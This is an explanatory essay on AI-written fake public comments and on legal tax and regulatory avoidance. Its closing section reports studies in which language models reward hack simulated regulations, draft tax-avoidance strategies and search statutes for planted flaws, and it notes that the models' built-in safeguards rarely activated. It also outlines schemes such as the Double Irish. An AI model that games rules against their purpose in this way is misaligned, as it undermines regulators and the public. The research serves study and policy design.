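The largest known case of fake comments happened before language models could write convincing letters. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its repeal of net neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging more for faster delivery. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, including some on each side (Arbel 2021).

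Broadband for America, a group funded by the broadband industry, spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. That is about 50 cents each. It hired lead generators, marketing firms that collect people's details, which promised rewards such as gift cards and an e-book of chicken recipes. The attorney general found that the fake comments used real people's names without their consent. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million. The investigation found no evidence that the broadband companies themselves knew directly of the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

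Companies could already afford to submit huge numbers of comments at 50 cents each, so AI matters more because it could make them less likely to get caught. Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* in 2021 that investigators had detected the scheme because it was fairly crude, and that AI would produce more convincing comments. There was already some evidence for this. Tech Policy Press' *Fake net neutrality comment campaign a harbinger of automated disinformation to come* describes a Harvard student who used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to submit nearly 1,000 comments to a Medicaid website in 2019. Volunteers couldn't tell them from real ones.

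A more recent campaign in Southern California may have used AI. In June 2025 the board of the region's air quality agency voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have charged fees on new gas heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten. A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign.

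Nobody has established who paid for the campaign, since Klink did not answer that question. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules, but that does not show that either company paid. It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the comments. CiviClick sells AI tools for personalising messages. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that its chief executive has denied using AI in this campaign.

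The third uncertainty is how many of the emails were fake. The agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them. Several emails came from a single CiviClick address under different names, and one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his staff had written. But CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people from a database of advocates. If so, 20,000 emails would mean a response rate of about 4 percent, which is high but possible for people who have supported campaigns before.

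It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced it, and one changed vote would have produced a tie. However, a US attorney had also threatened to challenge in court any bans or penalties on gas appliances, and Klink says almost 40 local governments opposed the rules.

Officials near San Francisco received similar emails about their own air quality rules through another platform, Speak4. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) links that campaign to a coalition organised by the Bay Area Council, a business association. Ten people whose names appeared on the emails told the San Francisco Chronicle they had never sent them.

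A much smaller number of suspicious comments caused trouble in Ohio. In 2026 the state's Power Siting Board refused a permit for Crossroads Solar, a proposed 94-megawatt solar farm. Canary Media, a news site, had found at least 34 comments whose writers apparently gave false names or lied about living in the county. Solar Builder's *Did fake public comments cancel a 94 MW Ohio solar project?* notes that Canary could match only one of the names to its stated town. Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that the project met every other legal requirement, but the board decided it failed to "serve the public interest".

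There is no evidence that a company or an AI model was behind the Ohio comments, and one person could type 34 of them in a day. The board acknowledged some looked suspicious but relied on local governments' opposition, according to SEJ's *Ohio Blocks Big Solar Farm, Despite Apparently Fake Public Comments*. But comment numbers have mattered in the board's earlier decisions. State law doesn't define the public interest, and Ohio Capital Journal (2025) reported that the board had denied several solar permits entirely or mainly because a large share of comments, or the local governments, opposed them.

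### Real people who use chatbots

Filing a comment in a stranger's name is fraud, whether a person or a machine writes it. A campaign group is normally allowed by law to write letters for supporters who agree to send them, as the hydrogen groups did with their templates. Someone who asks a chatbot to help explain how a rule would affect their own business is using the comment process as intended. An agency can't tell which of these has happened just from knowing that AI wrote a comment.

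Honest use of AI could create more work for agencies than fraud does, because an official can set aside a forged form letter fairly quickly, but a well-argued objection needs a proper answer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes Objector, a British service for people who oppose building plans near their homes. Its founders, a couple in Kent, estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours trying to navigate the planning system. Their software searches a planning application for grounds for objection, ranks them by likely impact, and writes letters and speeches. The customers are real people with real complaints, and the letters cite planning policy.

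AI drafting also helps people who could not otherwise take part, including people with disabilities. It could weaken the advantage businesses gain in rulemaking by submitting a large share of the comments.

As it stood in June 2026, California's SB 1159 excluded AI systems and robots from the "persons" who may comment or request records. The committee analysing the bill proposed protecting people who use AI to help them take part, and banning anyone from falsely presenting a message as a real person's. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected that the bill would put up barriers without doing much about fraud. The governor approved it on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026).

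The bill also allowed agencies to use the AI detection tools that another California law requires large developers to provide. The committee describes those tools as covering audio, images and video, but most public comments are text. Even a text detector that wrongly flagged only 2 percent of human writing would flag 900 comments if people wrote 45,000 on a proposed rule.

### Why the count can mislead

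*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require federal agencies to consider how many comments they receive on a proposed rule. A company that sends 20,000 versions of one argument should therefore get the same answer as a company that sends one.

Floods of comments are also rare. Marcum and Paine, who both handled public comments in earlier federal jobs, analysed 62,432 rulemaking dockets on regulations.gov, the website most federal agencies use, and found that few reach 100,000 comments. But large dockets are becoming more common, and the average number of comments published each year rose from about 279,000 in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million in 2016–2025. The increase did not come from agencies opening more dockets. AI can't have started this growth, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, but it may be adding to it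 now.

Some reported floods of comments never happened. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov could say how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad tested this on a land management docket, and the total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, when the site had published about 165,000. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September but did not correct the old totals. In October, the site still showed 656,575 comments received and 4 posted for a maintenance order on one Airbus model. GAO's figures for the two IRS dockets are safer evidence because they count posted comments.

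The number of comments probably matters more to state and local boards than to federal agencies. The Southern California board's elected and appointed members rarely hear from the public, so 20,000 emails could make them think voters are angry. Such boards also have fewer staff to check who sent the emails. A company that wants to influence a decision by sending many comments has more reason to try it there than at the IRS.

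### Identity checks, sorting tools and limits

The Southern California agency is considering a secure portal for comments. Requiring senders to confirm their identity would make it harder to use a stranger's name, but many honest people might not complete the extra step. When the agency wrote to 172 supposed senders, 167 did not reply. If it had counted only confirmed letters, it would have kept two and thrown out any genuine letters from people who ignored the message. Regulations.gov accepts anonymous comments, which protects people such as employees who criticise their own industry. Identity checks also would not reduce the work created by Objector's customers or by a company that files a very long comment under its own name.

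Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated. Screening them out looks legally risky for federal rules. If the IRS's lawyers are right that every unique comment counts, an agency could lose in court for ignoring a good point because a chatbot phrased it.

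Sorting comments by meaning is more promising. A language model can group a letter about small brokers with one about family firms if both make the same complaint, which text-matching software can't do. If a model sorted 45,000 letters into 300 groups and an official read five from each, the reading would take 125 hours, or about three working weeks. GAO used a model this way in its own review to summarise public suggestions about which tax rules the Treasury should write next. GAO found five themes and cautioned that another method might find others.

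An AI tool that groups similar comments can miss a new point in one of them. If a docket contained 50 significant points and the tool caught 98 percent of them, it would still miss one, and a company could base a lawsuit on it. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn rules made with AI's help, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). An agency could reduce the risk by having people read every comment that the tool can't easily group, though this would use some of the time saved. If the comments raise 200 separate objections, sorting them also doesn't reduce the work of answering each one.

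Limits on length or on the number of comments per person would deal with that problem more directly. But they would also exclude useful material, because the longest comments often contain data the agency lacks. A large company could get around the limits by spreading its objections across subsidiaries and trade associations, while a small group with one expert could not.

A milder measure limits what the agency publishes instead of what people may send. The Environmental Protection Agency posts one representative letter for each mass campaign. On a rule about protected waters whose comment period closed in October 2026, it had received 121,798 comments and posted 2,095, including 47 of these representative letters. This keeps the public file readable and turns nobody away, but it works best when the letters are identical. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body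 that advises agencies on procedure, recommended a similar approach in 2021, before most people had access to a chatbot. It is now working on new recommendations, and in October 2026 it requested public input on how agencies should process comments.

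## How legal avoidance works and what limits it

A company that fails to change a rule can still look for a lawful way around it. Good advice on this is expensive, so cheap advice from AI should lead to more avoidance unless something other than price is holding companies back.

### The parts of a scheme

An avoidance scheme consists of a goal, the legal texts it relies on, one or more steps, and an argument that the steps satisfy the texts. Puff Bar's scheme had only one step, switching to laboratory nicotine. The Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, which Schneier uses as an example of a legal vulnerability, had several.

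US companies used the Double Irish arrangement to keep their profits from foreign sales almost free of tax. It relied on a difference between the Irish and US definitions of where a company belongs. Ireland taxed certain companies according to where their managers ran them, while the United States went by where they were registered. A company registered in Ireland but run from Bermuda therefore counted as foreign in both countries.

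The US parent first transferred the foreign rights to its software or designs to a company of this kind. Another Irish company, run from Ireland, sold the products and paid most of its profit to the Bermuda-run company as royalties. The royalties went through a Dutch company because Ireland could tax royalties sent straight to Bermuda but not those sent to the Netherlands, and the Netherlands did not tax them when they left.

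Suppose the selling company made €100 million before royalties and paid out €95 million in royalties. It would have owed Irish tax at 12.5 percent on the remaining €5 million, or €625,000 instead of €12.5 million. Bermuda had no corporate income tax, and US tax was generally due only when the parent brought the money home.

The argument was that each company had obeyed the law of every country it dealt with. That argument would have failed if, for example, officials had shown that managers in Dublin were really running the Bermuda company. A good adviser has to foresee such challenges, which is harder than drafting the contracts.

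A company can sometimes keep a legal avoidance scheme going by changing one part of it. Apple kept billions in profits in subsidiaries that exploited differences between US and Irish law. When Irish officials cracked down, Apple moved the arrangement to Jersey, as Pollman (2019) recounts in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*.

### Ways to pay less tax

The economist Joseph Stiglitz (1986) wrote in *The General Theory of Tax Avoidance* that most common ways of avoiding income tax use one or more of three methods. He was writing about individuals, but companies use the same methods.

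One way to avoid tax is to delay it. If a taxpayer can earn 5 percent a year after inflation, a $1 million bill due in ten years costs $614,000 in today's money. The government loses much less than the taxpayer gains, because it can borrow at a lower interest rate. Stiglitz put the real interest rate on US government debt at under 0.75 percent on average from 1950 to 1984, and at that rate a ten-year delay costs the government about 7 percent of the tax.

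Another method is to move income to someone who pays a lower rate. In 1983 a couple with four children could save up to $90,700 a year by setting up eight trusts for them. At an income of $745,400, the lowest at which a couple could save that much, the trusts cut their average tax rate from 47.9 to 35.7 percent. Multinationals do something similar when they shift profits between subsidiaries. Reddy (2026), in *New study shows proposed UN tax convention could see countries recover nearly...*, describes profit shifting as booking profits in places with lower taxes than where the company earned them.

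The remaining method is to turn highly taxed income into a kind that the law taxes less. Suppose an investor borrows $1 million at 10 percent to buy gold, and its price also rises by 10 percent. Before tax, the investor breaks even. But at the US rates of the time, a top-rate taxpayer could save $50,000 by deducting the $100,000 of interest and pay only $20,000 in tax on the $100,000 gain, leaving a profit of $30,000.

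The government doesn't necessarily lose that $30,000, because the lender owes tax on the interest. If the lender pays the same rate as the investor, its tax cancels out the deduction. Stiglitz therefore warns against adding up what individual taxpayers save and calling the total a loss to the Treasury.

Stiglitz also showed that if people could borrow and trade freely at no cost, they could use such methods to avoid all tax on investment income without taking any risk. Since people do pay tax on investments, either markets must work less smoothly or taxpayers must lack "astuteness". He thought both were probably important but could not say which mattered more. A language model can supply astuteness, but it can't get a small firm the same loan terms as a large one.

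Stiglitz's methods all rely on differences in the timing or rate of a tax. A company can also exploit the wording of a definition, as the nicotine companies did. In the 1920s, jukebox operators avoided copyright fees through an exception for "coin-operated machines" that lawmakers had intended for penny arcades. Much later, the internet radio company Pandora bought a broadcast radio station, hoping to qualify for the lower music royalties that broadcasters' online services paid. The law did not forbid this, though lawmakers had evidently not anticipated it.

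### The same methods outside tax

Lawyers call the broader practice regulatory arbitrage. In *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010), the law professor Victor Fleischer defines it as structuring a deal to exploit a gap between the deal's economic substance and its legal treatment.

A numerical limit encourages companies to design products that fall just below it. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, Nvidia sold a version there with data connections slow enough to comply. Companies can do this without a clever reading of the law because the regulator has published the number.

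Companies also move activities to places with more convenient laws. Facebook had managed the data of 1.5 billion users outside Europe from Ireland, where corporate taxes were low. Before the EU's stricter privacy law took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms so that its US headquarters handled that data instead. The founders of Kazaa, a music-sharing service that faced lawsuits in the Netherlands, sold the software to a company registered in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law.

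Ownership tests work much like numerical limits. US Treasury sanctions automatically cover any company in which sanctioned people together own at least half. If those people reduce their combined stake from 60 to 49 percent, the sanctions no longer cover the company automatically, although they may still have a lot of influence over it.

Some companies limit their legal obligations by choosing a favorable legal category, rather than by relocating or staying below a numerical threshold. Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors, which spares it many of the costs of employing them. People still disagree about whether this is a loophole or an accurate description of the work, and courts in different countries have reached different conclusions.

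### What holds companies back

According to Pollman's summary, Fleischer lists five constraints that keep companies from using more of the many gaps between laws: legal rules against avoidance, transaction costs, professional constraints, ethical constraints and political costs. Pollman adds public disapproval and the way laws come in bundles.

AI should greatly lower some transaction costs, such as those of finding a scheme, comparing versions of it and drafting the documents. But a scheme can also make the business itself work less well, and better legal advice doesn't fix that. Fleischer gives the example of a company that incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, although investors could oversee it more easily if it were incorporated in Delaware. Gnutella, another music-sharing system, avoided liability by having no central operator, but was unstable and performed poorly. Synthetic nicotine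 was also more expensive to make than ordinary nicotine.

Professional constraints depend on lawyers and accountants wanting to protect their reputations and licences. Fleischer thought such concern "almost seems quaint" because aggressive planning was so common. AI could weaken these constraints further by letting companies do without an outside adviser. In June 2026 the IRS office that oversees tax practitioners issued guidelines on AI (Bramwell 2026, *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals*). They tell practitioners to check what AI produces and to pass the savings on to clients (Gaetano 2026, *IRS rolls out AI guidelines for tax pros*). The guidelines are for professionals, so they don't cover a finance director who asks a chatbot for tax advice.

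However, a taxpayer who relied in good faith on a qualified adviser can sometimes escape penalties, and a chatbot's answer is unlikely to offer the same protection. Some companies will therefore still pay a lawyer to review and sign what a model has drafted. This costs less than having the lawyer invent the scheme, but the lawyer can still refuse to sign.

Fleischer considers ethical constraints equally weak. Developers could train models to refuse to help with aggressive schemes, but these are hard to distinguish from ordinary tax planning, and companies could switch to an open model.

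AI does little to reduce the legal and political constraints on avoidance. A well-drafted scheme can still fail under an anti-avoidance rule. A company that regularly needs government approval for mergers also has reason not to annoy officials, though a small firm that never asks for approval has much less to lose.

Public disapproval also affects large companies more than small ones. London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017, and the company got a shorter one in 2018 after accepting new oversight. Pollman treats this as a downside of aggressive arbitrage. The refusal is weak evidence for that, because the authority cited safety failings and Uber's use elsewhere of Greyball, a tool for hiding from regulators, which is closer to evasion. A better example is New York, where the city set a minimum wage for drivers that raised their pay by about 23 percent on average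 and took back some of what Uber had gained by not employing them.

Public disapproval can limit legal avoidance only if people know about the scheme. They can see Uber's cars, but hardly anyone outside a tax office would hear that a furniture wholesaler had reclassified part of its income.

Finally, a company can rarely choose one of a country's laws without accepting others. Facebook's Irish base gave it low taxes but also put it under European privacy law, until the company found a way to separate the two. A firm that moves to Vanuatu for its copyright law may struggle to find investors and engineers there. AI might get better at spotting which laws a company can separate, but it can't supply the investors and engineers.

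### When a scheme pays

A simple calculation shows how much the price of advice matters. Let S be the tax a scheme would save, q the chance that the authorities strike it down, f the penalty as a share of the tax, and C the cost of advice. If the scheme survives, the company keeps S. If it fails, the company has to pay the tax after all, plus a penalty of fS. Ignoring interest and legal fees, the scheme pays if:

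(1 − q)S − qfS > C

The same condition is equivalent to S > C / (1 − q(1 + f)), where the right-hand side is the break-even saving. If q is 20 percent and f is 20 percent, a common US penalty rate, the company expects to keep 76 cents of each dollar saved. If advice costs $500,000, the scheme has to save about $658,000 to break even. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, the break-even saving falls to about $6,600.

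| Chance that the scheme fails (q) | Break-even saving, advice at $500,000 | Break-even saving, advice at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $532,000 | $5,300 |
| 20% | $658,000 | $6,600 |
| 50% | $1.25 million | $12,500 |
| 80% | $12.5 million | $125,000 |
| 83.4% or more | Never pays | Never pays |

The risk of failure, q, matters far more when it is high than when it is low. It would have to rise from 20 percent to nearly 83 percent to cancel the full effect of the cheaper advice. With a 20 percent penalty, no scheme is profitable if q is above about 83 percent, however cheap the advice. A 40 percent penalty lowers that ceiling to about 71 percent.

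Cheap advice may itself raise q by being wrong. In an opinion article, *AI is creating a new class of tax liability*, Farris (2026) describes accountants having to refute clients' AI-generated ideas about tax law before those ideas trigger an audit. Suppose a company could save $50,000 and a chatbot tells it the risk is 20 percent. After paying $5,000 for the advice, it expects to gain $33,000. If the true risk is 90 percent, it should expect to lose $9,000. Such mistakes won't necessarily put people off AI advice quickly, since the bill may arrive years later.

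However, q also depends on whether the authorities check. If they examine one firm in ten and would win nine cases out of ten, q is only 9 percent, and even a very weak scheme looks profitable. US tax practitioners are not allowed to consider the chance of escaping an audit when they advise clients. A company that does its own calculation can consider it, although filing a position it knows to be wrong is evasion.

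Advice is also only part of what a scheme costs. If the company must spend another $50,000 on foreign offices, filings and accounts, cheaper advice lowers the break-even saving tenfold, from about $724,000 to $72,000, instead of a hundredfold. Cheaper advice should make the most difference to schemes that consist mainly of paperwork, such as rewording a contract or choosing a different tax treatment on a form.

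### How known schemes could spread

AI could increase legal avoidance by making advice cheaper, even if it finds no new loopholes. Suppose a known scheme could save 20 large firms $2 million each per year and 5,000 smaller firms $40,000 each. If advice costs $500,000, only the large firms use the scheme, and they save $40 million in total. If advice costs $5,000, the smaller firms use it too, and total savings rise to $240 million, before counting any the authorities disallow. But if the scheme also costs $50,000 to run, the smaller firms stay out, because each would expect to keep only about $30,000 of its savings.

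Tove Ryding of the European Network on Debt and Development told Reddy that small and medium-sized enterprises "are not able to use international loopholes" and have to compete with multinationals that do. AI might make that competition fairer by giving smaller firms access to such schemes, while costing governments more. A model can explain a scheme that textbooks describe more easily than it can invent a workable one, which the leading models of 2025 could not do consistently.

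Advisers have had reasons to keep a scheme secret, because secrecy lets them go on selling it and delays regulators in closing the loophole. In some countries, features such as a promise of confidentiality or a fee that depends on the tax saved can oblige people to report a scheme to the tax authority (Michel 2026, *Indicator deep dive*). A firm that gets the idea from its own software promises nobody confidentiality and pays no such fee, so its scheme may not have either feature.

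In ordinary financial arbitrage, traders compete away a price difference by exploiting it. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that the gain from regulatory arbitrage instead lasts as long as the difference in regulatory cost. The thousandth company to use a scheme could save as much as the first. That seems right for profit shifting inside one company, but it is less true when a scheme needs a partner who can demand a share. In Stiglitz's example of tax-exempt local government bonds, if every investor faced the same tax rate, competition would push the interest down until the issuing governments received the whole benefit.

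As a scheme spreads, q should eventually rise, because a tax authority is more likely to notice 5,000 unusual returns than 20. It can then issue one ruling against all of them. Firms that adopt the scheme late may therefore face worse odds than the early adopters whose success attracted them.

### How much tax companies avoid

The Tax Justice Network, a UK-based advocacy group, regularly estimates lost tax revenue, but its headline figures measure different things. In November 2026, its report *The State of Tax Justice 2026* put the annual loss from cross-border tax abuse at $583 billion. That total includes losses from individuals hiding wealth offshore, which is often illegal.

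Tax Justice Network's *The State of Tax Justice 2025* (2025) estimated that corporations alone accounted for $1.7 trillion in lost tax worldwide from 2016 to 2021, or about $283 billion a year. The group's 2024 press release, *World losing half a trillion to tax abuse*, gave higher figures of $311 billion for 2016 and $347 billion for 2021, presumably because the group later revised its data or method. Roughly $300 billion a year is a fair but imprecise summary.

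Tax Justice Network's *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (November 2026) estimates that countries would gain $394 billion a year from a new system that taxed multinationals where they do business. The estimate depends on the design of that system as well as on how much tax companies avoid now.

By the 2025 estimate, the United States lost $271 billion to its own multinationals over the same six years, or about $45 billion a year. US multinationals cost governments worldwide $495 billion, or about $83 billion a year. Schneier cites estimates that US companies avoided nearly $200 billion in tax in 2017, more than twice that annual figure. Such differences are common because researchers have to guess where companies would have reported their profits if tax had played no part.

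The US tax gap, which the IRS projected at $696 billion for 2022, is a different measure from these figures. It is the difference between what taxpayers legally owe and what they pay on time, and most of it comes from people and businesses under-reporting their income. If an avoidance scheme is legal, the company never owed the tax, so the scheme doesn't add to the gap. AI could therefore increase legal avoidance considerably without changing the official tax gap.

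The Tax Justice Network's corporate estimates cover multinationals, which could already afford expensive advisers. If cheap advice led thousands of purely domestic firms to adopt a paperwork scheme, these estimates would not include the lost revenue either.

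## What AI systems have found when searching for loopholes

Cheap advice can spread existing schemes, but Schneier's argument also depends on AI finding new loopholes faster than governments can close them. Since 2025, researchers have tested models on simulated regulations, tax problems and statutes with hidden flaws, and have turned tax law into code that a program can search. These systems rediscovered many known loopholes and produced a few that seem new, but nobody has yet shown that a court would uphold any of the new ones.

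### Reward hacking under simulated rules

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers of the score did not intend, as the robot vacuum did when it drove backwards. It is a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, because a score rarely captures everything the designers want. Liu and colleagues begin by observing that regulations have the same weakness, because they set thresholds, exceptions and measurable targets but leave much of their purpose unstated. If a government funds schools by their graduation rates, for example, schools have a reason to push out weak students before they fail.

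*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* introduces 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two are based on real rules with well-documented loopholes, such as the US rules on when company insiders may sell shares. A few of these are private rules, such as basketball's salary cap. The researchers removed the fixes that later closed these loopholes and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 systems contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 move those same loopholes to invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

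Training in each system went in rounds:

1. The model read the rules, its role, the scoring criteria and any patches so far, then wrote six plans for getting a high score. Its instructions did not tell it to look for loopholes.
2. A separate model acted as the simulator. It matched each plan to actions from a fixed list, worked out their consequences from rules set in advance and calculated a score. The model in training never saw the list or those rules.
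3. A plan that broke a patch earned nothing. Any other plan earned half a point, or a full point if it beat the best score so far, plus up to one more point for its rank among the six.
4. Training pushed the model towards plans that had earned more than the average of the six.
5. The simulator's model wrote a patch for each successful exploit, and the model in training saw it in the next round.

After ten rounds, or 60 plans, Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, had rediscovered 61.25 percent of the historical patches on average. A patch counted as rediscovered if at least one of the model's strategies exploited the gap that the patch had closed. Of the strategies the model found, 90.85 percent matched a historical patch. Four other open models rediscovered between 46 and 52 percent of the patches. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring criteria by 20 delayed the first success but barely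 changed the share of patches rediscovered. The models' built-in safeguards rarely activated.

Broad plans probably inflate these scores. In a system based on airline ticket rules, one plan matched nine of the ten historical patches. It combined hidden-city ticketing (booking a cheaper flight that connects through the real destination and skipping the last leg) with travelling with only hand luggage, comparing fuel surcharges and several other tricks, including a familiar tip from travel websites to book in the browser's incognito mode. A plan that lists every known way to fly cheaply will match most of the patches. Breadth also helps explain how the first successful plan in each system could alone match 44 percent of the patches.

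The researchers extended five of the rule systems to 100 rounds to see whether patching would eventually stop the model. The model found 219 distinct loopholes in total, from 12 in the salary cap to 65 in the airline rules, and the systems accumulated 198 patches. Many patches banned the visible form of an exploit but not its underlying mechanism, so later plans could follow the wording of the patch and still use the same mechanism.

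The patches reduced what the model could gain. In three of the five systems, the model reached its best score within about the first dozen rounds, and in the other two by round 50. By the last round, the share of plans that passed the checks had fallen to zero in four systems. A model wrote the patches, and a careful legislative drafter might have targeted the mechanism sooner, so the experiment can't show how long real patching would have to continue.

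### The drug-patent example

One of the five systems simulated the Hatch–Waxman Act, the US law on generic drugs. When a generic maker challenges a patent and the brand-name company sues, the FDA generally has to wait up to 30 months before approving the generic. Brand-name companies found they could get several delays for the same drug by suing over additional patents. The first patch in the model's training run closed this loophole, as Congress had done in 2003 by allowing only one 30-month delay for each generic application.

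The next patches limited "pay for delay", in which a brand-name company settles the lawsuit by paying its rival to stay off the market. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2013 that such deals could be challenged under antitrust law. Later patches limited the number of lawsuits per drug and the extra protection a company could get for new versions of an old drug. They also restricted "product hopping", in which a company moves patients to a slightly changed product before the generic arrives. Congress had considered bills on these practices but had not passed them by 2026.

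The model's run therefore followed the order of the real reforms and then continued into reforms that Congress had only debated. The match could be chance, since three steps fall in the right order one time in six and Liu and colleagues picked this example from 32 systems. They call the match a tendency, not a guarantee. Money may also explain the order, since both Congress and a model optimizing for a high score would tend to deal with the most lucrative loophole first. Product hopping has also been a public controversy for years, so the model's training data probably covered it.

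### How much came from memory

Liu and colleagues compared training with three search methods that left the model unchanged. Each method was allowed 60 plans per system. The table gives the percentage of patches that each method rediscovered.

| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Same loopholes in invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 60 plans at once, with no feedback | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
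| Prompting in rounds, with new patches each time | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

On the real rules, training added only 7.5 points to what the model could already do in one pass. Much of that existing ability may be memory, because the loopholes came from news reports, forums and policy documents, and the model's training text probably included similar accounts.

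Memory can't fully explain the results, because plain sampling also found 60.60 percent of the patches in invented worlds, such as a magical academy, whose loopholes never appeared in the news. These loopholes follow familiar patterns, such as hitting a target while defeating its purpose, and a language model helped write the scenarios, but the model being tested still had to recognise the patterns in an unfamiliar setting.

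Training did worse than sampling in the invented worlds, which also weakens the claim that reinforcement learning makes models better at finding loopholes. However, a model trained only on the real rules scored over 15 points higher on both kinds of planted loophole than models trained directly on the systems containing them. Practice on real rules may therefore teach a general skill, although this comparison used the best of several saved versions of the model, which inflates its score.

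The evidence for new loopholes is weaker. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, 12.8 percent of the trained model's strategies on real rules matched no known patch. These are possible discoveries at most, and no lawyer checked them. Some may be old tricks that no regulator has patched, and others may not work at all.

Models also did the simulating and the judging, and human checks of both came out fairly well. People agreed with the judging model on 93 of 100 sample matches and accepted about 90 percent of the simulator's readings of plans. The model in training doesn't seem to have learnt the simulator's biases instead of the rules. When the researchers asked it which of two plans would score higher, it was right 53.7 percent of the time, little better than chance. A bigger limitation is that the simulated authorities followed a script, whereas a real regulator or judge can reject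 a plan because it defeats the purpose of the rule.

### Tax strategies written from scratch

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, a human expert rather than a simulator judged what worked. The researchers reconstructed 36 known US tax strategies, 29 of them from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. The IRS leaves out the details to avoid providing a manual, and filling them in took at least nine hours of expert time per strategy. Tax lawyers who can do this often charge more than $1,000 an hour. Of the 36 strategies, 21 exploit the wording of the law without relying on delaying tax or shifting income to someone else.

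For each of the 36 cases, two models from 2024 received the relevant legal texts and the client's situation and goals, and had to write out the steps of a complete strategy. The expert gave full marks to any strategy that worked legally, met the goals and made basic commercial sense, even if it differed from the known one. OpenAI's o1-preview got full marks on 11 of the 36 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 7. Memory seems to have helped less here than with the simulated rules, because a model that had memorised the known strategies could have repeated them for full marks.

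One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. In outline, the taxpayer and other investors share a fund, and the taxpayer ends up with most of a loss while the others take most of the matching gain. The researchers found no earlier version in court decisions or IRS documents, but advisers guard their plans closely, so somebody may have used it privately. The model also had a good deal of help. The prompt was based on a related known strategy, so people had already picked the few relevant provisions out of hundreds of thousands of pages of tax law.

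The models were worse at recognising bad strategies. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that it would fail, then asked three newer models from 2025 whether the result was at least arguable. An expert would have said no every time. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the 36, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14 and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. The researchers had to remove ambiguities from the altered steps because the models kept assuming extra facts that would make the strategy work.

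The models were also bad at grading complete strategies. The correlation between their marks and the expert's ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Claude Sonnet 4 marked half of the strategies higher than the expert did and never gave a zero.

Current models would very likely do better on all of these tests, but nobody seems to have published a rerun with models from 2026. A rerun is harder because only five of the 36 strategies are public. The researchers held back the rest to keep them out of future training data and away from people who might use them to avoid tax. Every new strategy also needs an expert to grade it, which is expensive.

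### Flaws hidden in statutes

Finding a flaw that nobody has noticed is a better test of whether AI could get ahead of regulators than finding a famous tax scheme, because famous schemes are already described in court reports and newspapers. Such a flaw came to light in Australia in 2017. The constitution had barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901, but few people had worked out how this interacted with other countries' citizenship laws. Once this became clear, the deputy prime minister had to resign and the government's majority was in danger. The disruption lasted about 18 months, although the law had not changed.

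Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, tested whether models could find flaws of this kind. They had lawyers plant serious flaws in existing laws, each of which took three to ten hours. One lawyer slightly narrowed some definitions, so that conduct everyone would expect to be illegal fell outside the statute. The new definitions still read like plain English, and only someone who traced them through the rest of the text would notice the problem. The definition that failed to cover synthetic nicotine had much the same defect.

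Six models from 2025 received the original law and the altered version, with instructions to look for serious problems. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 10 percent of the planted flaws, with a margin of error of 13.5 points. The others found 2 to 7 percent. The paper gives no scores for lawyers, so it is unclear how hard the test was for people.

These scores are far below the 61 percent that Liu and colleagues reported, possibly because their model had 60 attempts at each system, usually had several patches it could match, and was looking for loopholes that had been in the news. Sadler and Sherburn accepted only one answer per law, and it had not been in the news. The comparison suggests that finding an unknown flaw is much harder than reconstructing a famous one. But a company searching real law would have one advantage over the models in Sadler and Sherburn's test, because a real statute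 may contain many flaws and the company needs only one that suits it.

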